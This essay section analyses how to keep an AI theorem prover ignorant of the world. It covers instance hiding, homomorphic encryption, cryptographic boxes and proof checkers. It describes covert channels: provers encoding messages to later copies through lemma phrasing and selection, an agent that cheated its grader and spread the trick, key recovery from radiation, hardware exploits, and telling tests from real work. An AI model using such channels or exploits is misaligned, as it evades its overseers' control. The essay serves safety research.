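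Drexler suggests a "more relaxed policy" for such cases. The system would still restart after each task, but it could keep finished products, such as theorems or circuit designs, in a compact standard form. In his sketch of an engineering system, a component called a curator decides which designs are new and good enough to store in a catalogue. A prover could have a similar catalogue of lemmas.

A catalogue can pass on more than mathematics. Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which one of 100 DeepMind mathematics agents found a way to cheat the grading system, and the trick spread to others through their shared library. A formal catalogue would be safer if it accepted only theorems with valid proofs, but even those can reveal something about earlier tasks. For example, a lemma about lists of exactly 8,192 items suggests that some earlier task involved such a list.

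A prover could also leave messages for later copies through how it phrases its lemmas. If it has 1,024 equivalent ways to state a lemma, the choice can convey 10 bits. To prevent this, a program would rewrite each lemma in the standard form before storing it. But no program can recognise every pair of equivalent statements, so the prover would still have some choice. Picking which 100 lemmas to include out of 1,000 can by itself convey about 464 bits.

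Developers can reduce these leaks by having a person or a simple program choose the lemmas and discard any that contain unusual constants. This filter would keep a lemma about lists of any length but discard the one about 8,192 items, even if a later task needed it.

None of this is necessary for lemmas that the prover finds before it sees its first specification, since they can't contain anything from one. Developers could let it work on pure mathematics for a long time and save its state before showing it any specifications, so that it has less to rediscover after each restart. Olejniczak and colleagues used more than 30,000 lemmas from Mathlib, the library of formal mathematics, just to rewrite statements, which suggests how many lemmas a saved state could hold.

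## Whether a specification can be hidden from the prover that uses it

Renaming, splitting and forgetting all leave the prover with formulas it can read. Cryptographers have studied a more ambitious approach, instance hiding, in which someone gets a powerful solver to answer a question while revealing only the question's length. If this worked for theorem proving, a prover could verify a memory controller without receiving any facts about memory.

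### Hiding a discrete logarithm

*On Hiding Information from an Oracle* (Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian, 1989) sets out the basic problem. A client wants to know f(x), the value of a function f at an input x, but can't compute it. A solver can compute f for any input. The client turns x into a disguised input y, gets f(y) from the solver, and works out f(x) from that. The disguise succeeds if the solver can't infer x from y.

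Some hard problems, such as the discrete logarithm, allow this. Dividing the successive powers of 2 by 11 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, after which the sequence repeats. The discrete logarithm of a remainder is its place in this sequence, so the logarithm of 9 is 6. Anyone can find the answer in such a short list, but if the divisor has a thousand digits, no known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer.

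Suppose the client wants the logarithm of 7 without revealing the 7:

1. The client picks a secret exponent at random from 0 to 9, say 5.
2. The client multiplies 7 by 2⁵, which gives 224, and sends the solver the remainder: 7 × 2⁵ = 4 (mod 11).
3. The solver replies that the logarithm of 4 is 2.
4. The client subtracts the secret exponent. The powers repeat every ten steps, so 2 − 5 = −3 is the same as 7 (mod 10).

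The answer is right, since 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 7. The client can check this without trusting the solver.

The ten possible secret exponents turn 7, or any other starting number, into ten different remainders. The solver therefore receives each remainder from 1 to 10 with equal probability, whatever the question. It learns that the client is interested in powers of 2 and the divisor 11, but even with unlimited computing power it learns nothing about the 7.

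The trick works because multiplication can turn any question of this kind into any other, with a known effect on the answer. Feigenbaum and Fortnow's *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* studies problems that a client can reduce to random examples of the same problem in this way. A random example of such a problem is about as hard as the hardest one, because anyone who could solve random examples could solve every example.

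Perfect hiding also removes whatever made a particular question easy. If the client had asked about 8, anyone would have recognised it as 2³, however large the divisor. After the disguise, the solver gets a random number and has to do the full calculation. Proofs about real systems are often feasible to find because engineers build those systems in a regular way, and a prover that could not see the regularity would lose that help.

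### Proof search and NP

Nobody knows a similar trick for theorems. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a perfect disguise exists.

If a statement has a proof of at most n symbols, anyone who has the proof can confirm this quickly by running a proof checker on it. Problems whose "yes" answers can be confirmed quickly form a class called NP. Deciding whether a statement has a proof that short is NP-complete, which means that the problem is in NP and that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it.

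For example, someone who wants to colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring countries differ can ask a prover for a short proof that such a colouring exists. If one exists, the proof lists each country's colour and shows that the colours differ across each border. If none exists, there is no proof, as long as the axioms are sound. A fast method for finding short proofs would therefore also colour maps quickly, and similar translations cover timetables, circuit layouts and thousands of other problems. Finding short proofs is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

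It makes little difference whether the client wants a yes-or-no answer or the proof itself. A prover that returns a proof has also answered "yes". Conversely, in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a standard way to build a proof from yes-or-no answers. The client first asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then 2, and so on, until the answer is "yes". It then asks whether some proof of that length begins with 0, and works out the remaining digits the same way, one at a time.

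### The theorem of Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that if a client can put a yes-or-no problem to one all-powerful solver while revealing only the length of each question, then both "yes" and "no" answers to that problem have short certificates. A certificate is information that lets anyone confirm an answer quickly, given a hint that is the same for all questions of that length.

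In proof search, a proof certifies a "yes" answer, but nobody knows of a comparable certificate for "no". Confirming that a statement has no proof of up to a million symbols seems to require ruling out an astronomical number of candidates.

*Complexity-theoretic limitations on blind delegated quantum computation* (Aaronson, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2017) gives a short version of the proof, which the discrete logarithm can illustrate. Suppose someone recorded the exchange above, in which the client sent 4 and the solver replied 2. Since the disguise is perfect, every other question could have led to the same message. For the question about 9, the secret exponent 6 would have produced it, because 9 × 2⁶ is 576, which leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone told this exponent can confirm that and then decode the recorded reply as 2 − 6 = −4, which is the same as 6 (mod 10), the logarithm of 9.

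The record is the hint, which can be used for every question of the same length. The secret exponent is the certificate for one particular question, and it may be very hard to find but is easy to check.

The same reasoning applies to any perfect disguise. If some question could never lead to the recorded message, a solver that received the message could rule that question out, so the disguise would be imperfect. For every question, whether its answer is "yes" or "no", there must therefore be a secret that turns it into the recorded message. When the client and solver exchange many messages, the record contains the whole conversation.

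If proof search had a perfect disguise, every problem in NP would have short certificates for its "no" answers. Chee Yap had shown that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. The hierarchy ranks problems by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they need. Whether there is a short proof is a first-level question. Whether there is a circuit with at most k parts that gives the right output for every input is a second-level question. After such a collapse, any problem with a hundred layers would have an equivalent with three.

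Complexity theorists consider a collapse of the hierarchy very unlikely, because each layer seems to allow harder problems, but nobody has ruled it out. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse, so a proof that it does not collapse would also show that P does not equal NP. This would mean that some problems whose "yes" answers are easy to confirm are not easy to solve.

The original argument requires perfect hiding. If even a tiny amount leaks, the recorded message might be impossible for some questions, which would then have no certificate. *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs* (Mu and Vasudevan, 2024) gives a way around this problem. In the systems it studies, the solver must also convince the client that a "yes" answer is right, and what the solver sees may differ very slightly from one question to another. The difference must shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n as the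 length n of the questions grows.

Mu and Vasudevan replace the single secret with the share of the client's random choices that lead it to accept, counting only choices that fit a recorded conversation. If the true answer is "yes", this share is large on average. An all-powerful party can then convince a sceptic of this with a known method for showing that a set is large without listing its members. Small leaks change the counts only slightly, so the argument still works. As before, no NP-hard problem can have such a system unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

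These results come from complexity theory, and applying them to AI provers is an inference. They concern proof search as a whole, so they don't rule out a disguise that works only for a narrower family of specifications. They also assume a solver with unlimited computing power, which no AI has, so there could still be a disguise that a real prover could break in principle but not in practice.

### Several provers

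The theorem is about a single solver, and a client with several can do much more if the solvers can't communicate with each other. *InstaHide* (2020), a paper on private machine learning, gives the simplest case. If f only multiplies its input by a fixed number, the client can pick a random r, ask one solver for f(x + r) and another for f(r), and subtract to get f(x). If the arithmetic is modulo a prime, each solver receives only a random number.

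For more complicated functions, Beaver and Feigenbaum found a method based on polynomials. Suppose a question consists of two bits, and the answer is 1 only if both bits are 1. The product of the two bits gives the right answer, and the product also makes sense for other numbers. To hide the question (1, 1), the client works with remainders after division by 5, picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and asks three solvers for a product each:

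- The first gets (1 + 2, 1 + 3) = (3, 4) and replies 2.
- The second gets (1 + 4, 1 + 6), which is (0, 2), and replies 0.
- The third gets (1 + 6, 1 + 9), which is (2, 0), and replies 0.

Each solver sees a pair that is equally likely to be any of the 25 possible pairs. The replies are the values of a quadratic polynomial at 1, 2 and 3, and the client wants its value at 0. For any quadratic polynomial, the value at 0 equals three times the first reply, minus three times the second, plus the third. Here the result is 6, which leaves the correct answer, 1, as the remainder when divided by 5.

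This method can hide any yes-or-no question of n bits with n + 1 solvers. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) reports that n solvers are enough even if they agree on a plan beforehand, and that two are enough if they could never coordinate. Copies of one prover would presumably count as having coordinated, since they start identical. To hide a one-megabyte processor model, developers would need millions of copies that can't communicate. According to Fortnow and Szegedy's *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions*, later work reduced the number of solvers, but the number needed still grows almost in proportion to the length of the question.

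A client doesn't even have to trust the solvers. *Instance-Hiding Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1993) showed that several solvers can convince a client of a hidden answer for a very large class of problems, including the search for short proofs.

The main difficulty is how much work each solver has to do. In the example, the polynomial was a simple product. For a general yes-or-no problem, it is a sum with one term for each possible question of the same length, which means about 10³⁰¹ terms for 1,000-bit questions. An all-powerful solver can add them up, but a superhuman prover would have to evaluate this polynomial at a random point, and its skill at finding proofs would be of little use.

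A client who sends the solvers only ordinary questions about whether proofs exist almost certainly can't hide the specification either. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that, at least when the client chooses all the questions in advance, no NP-complete problem allows this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to the third level. Fortnow and Szegedy found the same obstacle for a client who consults two solvers that may answer any kind of question but reply with only one bit each. Using several separate provers avoids the theorem's limit in theory, but nobody has a method that would work with the kind of provers developers might build.

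### Partial hiding and easier questions

If developers accept that the prover learns more than the length of a question, the theorem no longer applies and they can use simple methods. For example, they could mix a real specification with 63 invented ones and ask for a proof about each. If the prover finds all 64 equally likely to be real, the decoys hide 6 bits, but the prover has to produce 64 proofs instead of one. The constants in a rule for following distances might take about 50 bits, and hiding them this way would require over a quadrillion specifications. A single proof that covers all values of the constants hides the same bits, when such a proof exists.

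Decoys also have to be convincing. If a decoy specification describes a memory chip that keeps its data longer when hot, a prover that has seen many real specifications might recognise it as a fake.

Another way around the theorem is to ask only questions that are easier than proof search in general. Mu and Vasudevan show that if a client can hide one kind of question, the client can also hide any quickly computable combination of the answers. Developers could therefore hide a verification task if they could break it down into discrete logarithms or similar problems. But the known examples come mostly from number theory and algebra, and there is no reason to expect a proof about brakes or an operating system to break down into them.

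### Computing on encrypted data

The remaining possibility is to disguise the specification so that a prover could see through it only by solving a problem too hard to solve in practice. The best-known technology of this kind is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

A toy example with addition shows how homomorphic encryption works. To add 3 and 4 without revealing them, a client adds the secret number 20 to the 3 and 50 to the 4, then sends 23 and 54 to a host computer. The host returns the sum, 77, and the client subtracts 70 to get 7. A fully homomorphic scheme also allows multiplication, and the host can repeat both operations any number of times, so it can run any program on the encrypted data. Craig Gentry produced the first such scheme in 2009.

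The scheme's security rests on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are too hard for any feasible computer. A solver with unlimited computing power could break the encryption, so the scheme does not contradict the theorem. But the assumption is unproved, and a superhuman prover might find a way to solve those problems. Mu and Vasudevan list as open questions how far hiding based on computational hardness can go and what assumptions it would need to cover all of NP.

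A more basic problem with using homomorphic encryption to keep a prover ignorant is that it hides the data only from the host computer, which carries out the additions and multiplications, while the program that the host runs still works with the content. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on an encrypted prompt. The host had access to the model's weights and the length of the prompt, but not to the words. The model used its ordinary weights and computed approximately what it would have computed without encryption. If it would normally recognise that a prompt is about brakes, it can do so under encryption too.

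Developers therefore can't use this technology to hide a specification from the system that reasons about it. The program that searches for the proof has the specification. A prover that serves only as the host can run that program without access to the specification, but it is then just carrying out the program's steps, and the program has to be good enough to find the proof.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

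Homomorphic encryption may still be useful for a different purpose. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposes running a dangerous AI under encryption so that it can't affect anything outside. The host doesn't have the secret key. When the AI produces an answer, the host tests it, also under encryption, and people decrypt a single bit to see whether it passed. They decrypt more only if it did.

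Christiano argues that running the AI under encryption can't have any effect that a feasible computation could detect. Otherwise, someone could use the effect to distinguish an encrypted run of the AI from an encrypted run of a harmless program, which would break the encryption. The secret key is the weak point, because calculations that use it may give off radiation from which a sufficiently capable AI might recover the key.

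Christiano originally wanted the boxed AI to design a provably friendly AI, and several commenters doubted that anyone could write a test for friendliness. The box suits a prover better, because a proof checker can serve as the test. The box would also block some attacks on hardware. The host performs the same operations in the same order whatever the encrypted data contain, so the prover could not choose to activate one row of a memory chip repeatedly. The prover would also have no clock to time its own steps.

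But Christiano designed the box for an AI that can "think and examine all of the data we give him". The box limits what the AI can affect, not what it knows. If a boxed prover writes a program for a car's brakes, and people decrypt and install it, the program can affect things outside the box.

A post from July 2026, *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, recommends a different technique, secure multi-party computation. Three computers each receive a share of the data that looks random on its own. The shares are points on a polynomial, much as in the method with three solvers. Each computer can add its own shares without help, but the three have to exchange messages to multiply. The technique's security doesn't rely on any mathematical problem being hard to solve. In a demonstration with a simple grid simulation, it took only about three times as long as an ordinary run. It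 requires the operators to follow the rules and never pool their shares. Like Christiano's box, it doesn't limit what a prover learns from a specification.

### The cost of encrypted reasoning

Homomorphic encryption is much slower, although researchers are improving it quickly. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues' model took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 94.5 seconds with the same model on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

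Without encryption, the work should take roughly a hundredth of a second. An H100 can read the model's weights, about 16 gigabytes, in about 5 milliseconds, and the calculations add a few more. Encryption therefore still makes the model about 10,000 times slower on a single chip. Closing that gap would take nearly seven more improvements like the one between September and November.

Those figures cover only reading a prompt. To write a proof, a model has to produce tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it. Earlier systems sent every new token back to the client for decryption, which would be unsuitable for a box that depends on keeping the key away from the AI. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole process on the server. On one H100, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, took 4,630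 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds to produce a token.

Most of this computing time comes from the encryption itself. An encrypted value can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the host has to refresh it, which is slow. Kanpak and Unat reduced the number of refreshes per generated token from 11,751 to 1,072 by storing earlier results.

At 544 seconds per token, an attempt at a 10,000-token proof would take about 63 days, and somewhat longer in practice because the time per token rises with the length of the text. GPT-2 small is also far too weak to verify a processor. A search that tries many different proofs would be slower still. The host can't tell whether a proof has been found, so it can't stop early unless someone decrypts a bit that indicates this. It also has to run both branches of every conditional that depends on encrypted data, where an ordinary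 program would run only one.

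## Which reasons for ignorance survive a specification

No practical method lets a prover work on a specification without reading it, so developers who want help with real systems must accept that the prover will learn something. P4, the premise that this knowledge weakens the reasons for keeping the prover ignorant, could still be false, because a fact about the world such as how often a memory chip needs refreshing won't help anyone persuade a guard to open a door. P4 matters only for a prover that treats its specifications as descriptions of something real.

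### Manipulation and independent review

Reason 1 was that a system without human models is worse at manipulating people. A memory standard or a model of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, hardly affects this. A driving specification may disclose that people take about a second to react, but that doesn't show how to persuade them. A formal account of what people want would help a system manipulate them much more, since knowing what a person wants reveals what to offer and what to threaten.

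In a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who doubted the whole approach, Scott Garrabrant explained that he now saw the danger differently from how he and Ramana Kumar had described it in 2019. He thought that avoiding human models mainly made a system easier to oversee. With twenty years of effort, people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or people, but he saw no hope of telling whether it models people to help them or to manipulate them. If a system has no reason to model people at all, any sign that it is doing so can serve as a warning.

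A specification can make this alarm unusable even if it reveals very little. Suppose developers find that a prover's network represents agents that respond after a delay and can blame one another. That would be alarming if the prover worked only on memory chips, but a prover that works on traffic needs to represent such agents. The driving specification contains far too little information for manipulation, but the developers can no longer treat every sign of a human model as a fault. They could keep the alarm for other tasks by giving traffic problems to a separate copy of the prover.

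Reason 2 was that people's judgement of a design is better evidence if the system doesn't know how they judge. In the earlier invented example, two in ten bad designs looked good, and a favourable review raised the probability that a design was good to 82%. If the prover learned enough from a specification to make three in ten bad designs look good, that probability would fall to 75%, and with five in ten, to 64%. The review becomes less informative gradually, so a small disclosure does limited harm.

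The kind of fact a specification reveals also matters. The worry about audits in *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns how people judge a design rather than what they want. A requirement that cars not collide describes what people want. Mobileye's rules for assigning blame are closer to describing how people judge, because they predict how people will react to a collision. The two are hard to separate in practice, since engineers learn what people want largely by asking what they approve of.

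Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model humans either very well or not at all, depending on whether human modelling is a good idea, and recommend deciding this early in a design. By that standard, a rough formal account of human wishes is a poor compromise, because it could give a prover information about its reviewers without being accurate enough to replace them.

### The prover's situation and its machine

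Reason 3 was that a system can't reason about whether people are testing it or relying on it if it knows nothing of its own situation. Specifications of chips, protocols and brakes contain nothing about how people train AI, but they could still help a prover distinguish practice from real work because they look different from program-generated practice problems. Developers could reduce the difference by training on realistic specifications, but the prover would then retain more of the information in them.

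Theorems about AI weaken reason 3 the most, even when they contain no facts about any particular machine. During questions after the 2021 conversation, a listener pointed out that reasoning about agents in general might not count as modelling humans, although it might be nearly all that AI safety requires. Garrabrant thought such reasoning was already dangerous, though less so than reasoning about people. Shah thought developers who wanted to exclude every kind of thinking a system could use to betray them should probably exclude reasoning about agents too.

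Reason 4 was that a system that knows nothing of physical computers can't reason about the machine it runs on. Memory standards and processor models weaken this reason most, because they describe physical computers and contain clues about how they fail. To use these descriptions, a prover would also need evidence that they fit its own machine, and some influence over how that machine behaves. Developers can make the descriptions fit less well by running the prover on hardware designed differently from the hardware it verifies. But some facts apply across designs, such as the fact that every DRAM chip leaks charge.

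The 2024 forum exchange about provers trained only on mathematics centred on reason 4. One commenter argued that a slightly superhuman proof assistant would be safer than a general AI that knew about computers and people. The commenter granted that a vastly more powerful agent might escape without knowing anything about its hardware or operators, but thought a proof assistant would not need that much power. The sceptic replied that an AI doesn't have to know the colour of anyone's shoes to break out of its software. The sceptic also expected developers to keep connecting to the AI from their own computers to measure and debug it.

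The sceptic's argument works without any specification. A prover that can try things and observe the results can learn about its surroundings, and its initial ignorance only slows it down. So reason 4 depends at least as much on isolating the prover as on what its specifications contain. The commenter's position is plausible for a well-isolated system of modest ability, but neither side could say how much ability would be too much.

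Hardware specifications can also help make hardware harder to exploit. If a prover helps design a memory controller that provably keeps data intact under heavy use, engineers can build that controller and run later provers on it. Those provers may know more about memory, but they have less to exploit in the machine. No task involving human requirements has a similar benefit, because engineers can't replace people with versions that are harder to manipulate.

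### Five uses of a prover

The general argument suggests that a prover becomes less ignorant as it becomes more useful. Shah had made a similar argument in terms of information in his reply to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. The most useful systems will take in the most bits, and a system with enough bits understands people very well. Shah accepted that tools working from formal specifications might be an exception, but he expected their usefulness to have an upper limit.

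This exception is broad. An operating system kernel's specification can contain millions of bits about how a program should behave, almost none of which concern people. The engineers have already worked out what people's wishes imply for the machine, and the prover receives only the result. The amount of information a specification contains about the behaviour people want is therefore a poor measure of how much it reveals about people.

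The table compares five kinds of use. The grades are rough and apply to typical cases.

| Use | Usefulness for safety | Ignorance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pure theorems, such as a bound on a classifier's error rate | Moderate, because people have to choose the theorem and apply it | Almost none, except that theorems about agents and overseers weaken reason 3 |
| Abstract protocols, such as a model of TLS | High for communication, but narrow | Little: the idea of an attacker slightly weakens reason 1 |
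| Software on an idealised machine, such as a kernel whose memory never fails | High, since attackers often exploit faults in software | Little for programs in a language such as C, but a processor model weakens reason 4 |
| Physical systems, such as memory controllers and brakes | High for the system in question | Much of reason 4 for computer hardware, very little for brakes |
| Human requirements, such as who is to blame or what counts as harm | Potentially the highest, if people can state them correctly | Much of reasons 1 and 2, and of reason 3 if the requirement concerns AI |

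Usefulness and lost ignorance are both greater in the last row than in the first, but they don't consistently rise together in the rows between, because the subject of the disclosed facts matters more than their number. A specification of brakes describes the physical world in detail but hardly affects any of the four reasons. A prover may learn more about its own situation from a theorem about when an agent lets an overseer switch it off than from any data sheet, even though the theorem describes nothing physical.

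Software on an idealised machine seems to offer the best trade-off between a prover's usefulness and its ignorance of the world. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that keeping intruders out of computers helps AI safety, because intruders might steal or misuse powerful AI systems. A prover could help with much of the software that keeps them out while working with a model in which memory never fails. Developers would have to tell it more about the world only if they wanted a guarantee that covers the hardware too.

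### Whether a theorem would be enough

A prover that stays ignorant might be of little help with the problem that worries its designers, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend. Hubinger makes this objection to STEM AI, a proposed system that has knowledge of science and mathematics but no models of humans. It is the only one of his 11 proposals that he thinks nobody could use for research on this problem, known as alignment, because that research requires modeling people and STEM AI's safety comes from not modeling them. STEM AI might cure major diseases, but its inventions could make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer. Hubinger suggests using it to develop technologies that might help with alignment, such as simulating a whole human brain on a computer, though he is unsure whether this would work.

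The objection applies fully to human requirements, but only partly to the other uses. Securing a laboratory's computers gives alignment researchers more time, even though it is not itself alignment work. A prover could also help with the part of alignment research that is mathematics about learning and agents, but this would somewhat weaken reason 3.

Yudkowsky has a different reason to doubt that theorems would be enough. In remarks quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, he says that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, building one would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. But he doesn't know of a theorem that would do it. In his dialogue about the provability oracle, Bob says that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rarely know exactly which theorem they want. He says that if they had always had a perfect prover, some fields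 of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. When Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, Bob objects that it could then influence the design of future AI systems.

A discussion in May 2026 about the approach of superhuman mathematical AI addressed the same question. One participant saw basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solution would help much with advanced AI. Another replied that easily obtained proofs also help people find good definitions, because they can immediately test what a definition implies. This seems a fair answer to Bob, whose estimate counts only theorems that researchers have already settled on. A researcher with ten candidate definitions of a safe agent could have a prover look for unwelcome consequences of all ten overnight. But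 this helps only researchers who have candidates to test, and submitting them would give the prover ten descriptions of what people want from an AI.

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton (2025) expected theoretical alignment research, Hilton's own field, to gain significantly from AI that is superhuman at mathematics, though it might still face philosophical hurdles. Hilton thought AI could become vastly superhuman at mathematics within four to eight years while remaining worse than people at most office jobs. Such a system would take a couple of hours to formally prove or refute anything a mathematician could have settled informally in ten years. Hilton's main reason for this forecast was that a program can easily check answers in mathematics, and AI has tended to become superhuman with relatively little research effort where that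 is true, as in board games.

Hilton expected his system's training to involve translating ordinary mathematical writing into formal language, so it would not be a mathematics-only prover. He expected this because he found it hard to see how anything purely formal could capture which problems mathematicians find interesting. Minimo, the small prover that learns from axioms alone, illustrates the difficulty. As *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) explains, it looks for conjectures that are currently hard for it but that it can still prove. That standard keeps it improving, but it doesn't favour theorems that anyone needs.

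General models have since advanced very quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* recounts how Anthropic's model Fable, working alone, disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that Fable had found the counterexample by brute force. A general model like this already knows so much about the world that a specification can reveal little more to it. The four reasons for ignorance apply only to a prover that someone deliberately builds without such knowledge, and its developers would have to compete with systems that have it.

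Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that a very capable prover would stay ignorant. People prove theorems with abilities they also use to make tools and deal with one another, and they do mathematics by pursuing goals, proving one statement in order to prove another. An AI that learned to do mathematics in the same way might find it easier than expected to learn manipulation, so Yudkowsky hoped for a shallow prover that relied on memory and search. If he is right, how a prover reasons could matter more than whether it knows a few facts about memory chips.

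### Oversight without human models

In the 2021 conversation, Shah and Garrabrant also discussed what developers give up when they avoid human models, such as having people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results. Garrabrant argued that this feedback gives the AI a lot of information about people, and Shah came to agree, because nobody has a standard for good reasoning that doesn't depend on human judgement. Shah guessed that such feedback might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. In a sales or marketing system, it might add only 1%, because the task already contains so much human information.

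Without this feedback, an AI has to discover how to reason on its own and may end up with methods that people find alien. Garrabrant compared this to running an evolutionary process. He considered it a different kind of risk from manipulation, and wanted research on both because no existing approach satisfied him. Shah thought plans that used human feedback were more than a hundred times as likely to work.

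Shah also thought the benefits of ignorance would shrink as systems improved. He mostly accepted that an AI somewhat smarter than people could not betray them successfully if it knew nothing about them. But a far more capable AI with goals of its own might want more resources, and so have a reason to study the outside world. It could then learn about people quickly, and nobody would have trained it to care what they wanted. Garrabrant agreed that people should not rely on such systems forever.

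A prover loses less from the lack of human feedback than most systems, because a proof checker can fully evaluate a proof, while no program can do the same for a city's transit plan. But the checker evaluates only the finished proof, and a prover with an aim of its own could produce flawless proofs. Developers can inspect the network for signs of such an aim without training it on what they find. Very little information about people then reaches the prover, apart from the few bits conveyed when developers discard a suspicious network and keep another.

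### Proofs from a prover nobody trusts

A checked proof offers a basis for safety that doesn't require ignorance at all. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can validate a proof whatever the AI that wrote it wants. They divide the production of safe software into four steps:

1. Discover the knowledge and algorithms that the software needs.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
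4. Prove that the code meets it.

AI may carry out the first, third and fourth steps. People control the specification, with help from AI, and the AI never writes the proof checker. One checker for the formal language Metamath is about 300 lines of Python, short enough for a person to read in full.

Tegmark and Omohundro design for the case of a hostile AI that knows a great deal about computers and people. They want to extend proofs from software to chips, drones and machines that synthesise DNA. These devices would act only after checking a proof that the action is allowed. At the highest level, basic human values would constrain all the other rules. This plan would give AI systems every kind of specification that a mathematics-only prover is supposed to avoid. If it worked, P4 could be entirely true without making anyone less safe.

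Mathematicians have their own reasons for preferring proofs that a program can check. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how long conversations with general chatbots have led to new proof strategies, but a proof in ordinary prose can persuade its readers and still be wrong. On Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete*, the mathematician Emily Riehl describes an argument for discarding such proofs and asking the AI for formal ones. Reason 1 matters much less if nobody has to read the prover's explanations.

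Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that people can't be safe without proofs. By Gödel's completeness theorem, if a statement doesn't follow from a set of assumptions, then in some possible situation the assumptions are true and the statement is false. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI may find.

The inference is sound for a fully described computer with a finite number of states, but not for its physical surroundings. If engineers leave the 8-inch stopping distance out of Jackson's description of a lift, they can't prove that the lift stops at the right floor, even though the real one does, because a lift with worse brakes would also fit the description.

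### What a proof checker lets through

A checker can't test whether a specification describes what people need. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so a computer could meet this specification and still let the thief in. To rule this out, engineers would have to specify who is entitled to use a password and how a computer could recognise them, which would put facts about people into the specification.

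Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to help people make sure that a specification includes everything they care about. An AI that can point out what people have forgotten must know a good deal about what they want, so it needs the models of humans that reasons 1 and 2 are meant to exclude. A checker also can't confirm that the AI's list of omissions is complete.

An ignorant prover can help in a more limited way, by deriving consequences for people to inspect. In the aircraft example, it could prove from the specification that reverse thrust is never available while the wheels aren't turning. The prover can't identify this as dangerous, but a pilot who has landed on a wet runway might do so immediately. The prover needs no facts beyond those in the specification, though people still have to recognise the bad consequence among many harmless ones.

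A checker also doesn't control which valid answer the prover chooses. Suppose a specification asks for a schedule of 20 jobs and allows any order. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, valid schedules, so the choice could carry about 61 bits of information. Engineers can remove this freedom by requiring alphabetical order. It is harder to limit programs to one valid answer, because countless programs do the same thing, but engineers can require a language in which a program can only read its input and return a result. A sorting program in that language can't send commands to a weapon. Engineers can impose both restrictions without revealing anything about weapons or people to the prover.

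Restrictions like these work against harms that engineers can describe, and what the prover learns from them depends on the harm. To protect neighbouring rows in a memory chip, engineers have to disclose that heavy use of one row can disturb the rows near it. If they also require those rows to keep their data, the checker rejects every program that would disturb them in the model. The prover learns of the weakness but can't exploit it in a program that passes the check. Without that requirement, the prover has the same knowledge and the checker provides no protection.

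The prover's ignorance still gives some protection against harms that nobody has thought to exclude, but this protection is weakest when the specification concerns human requirements. Such a specification will probably leave out many harms, because human requirements are the hardest for people to state completely, and it also reveals the most about what people value.
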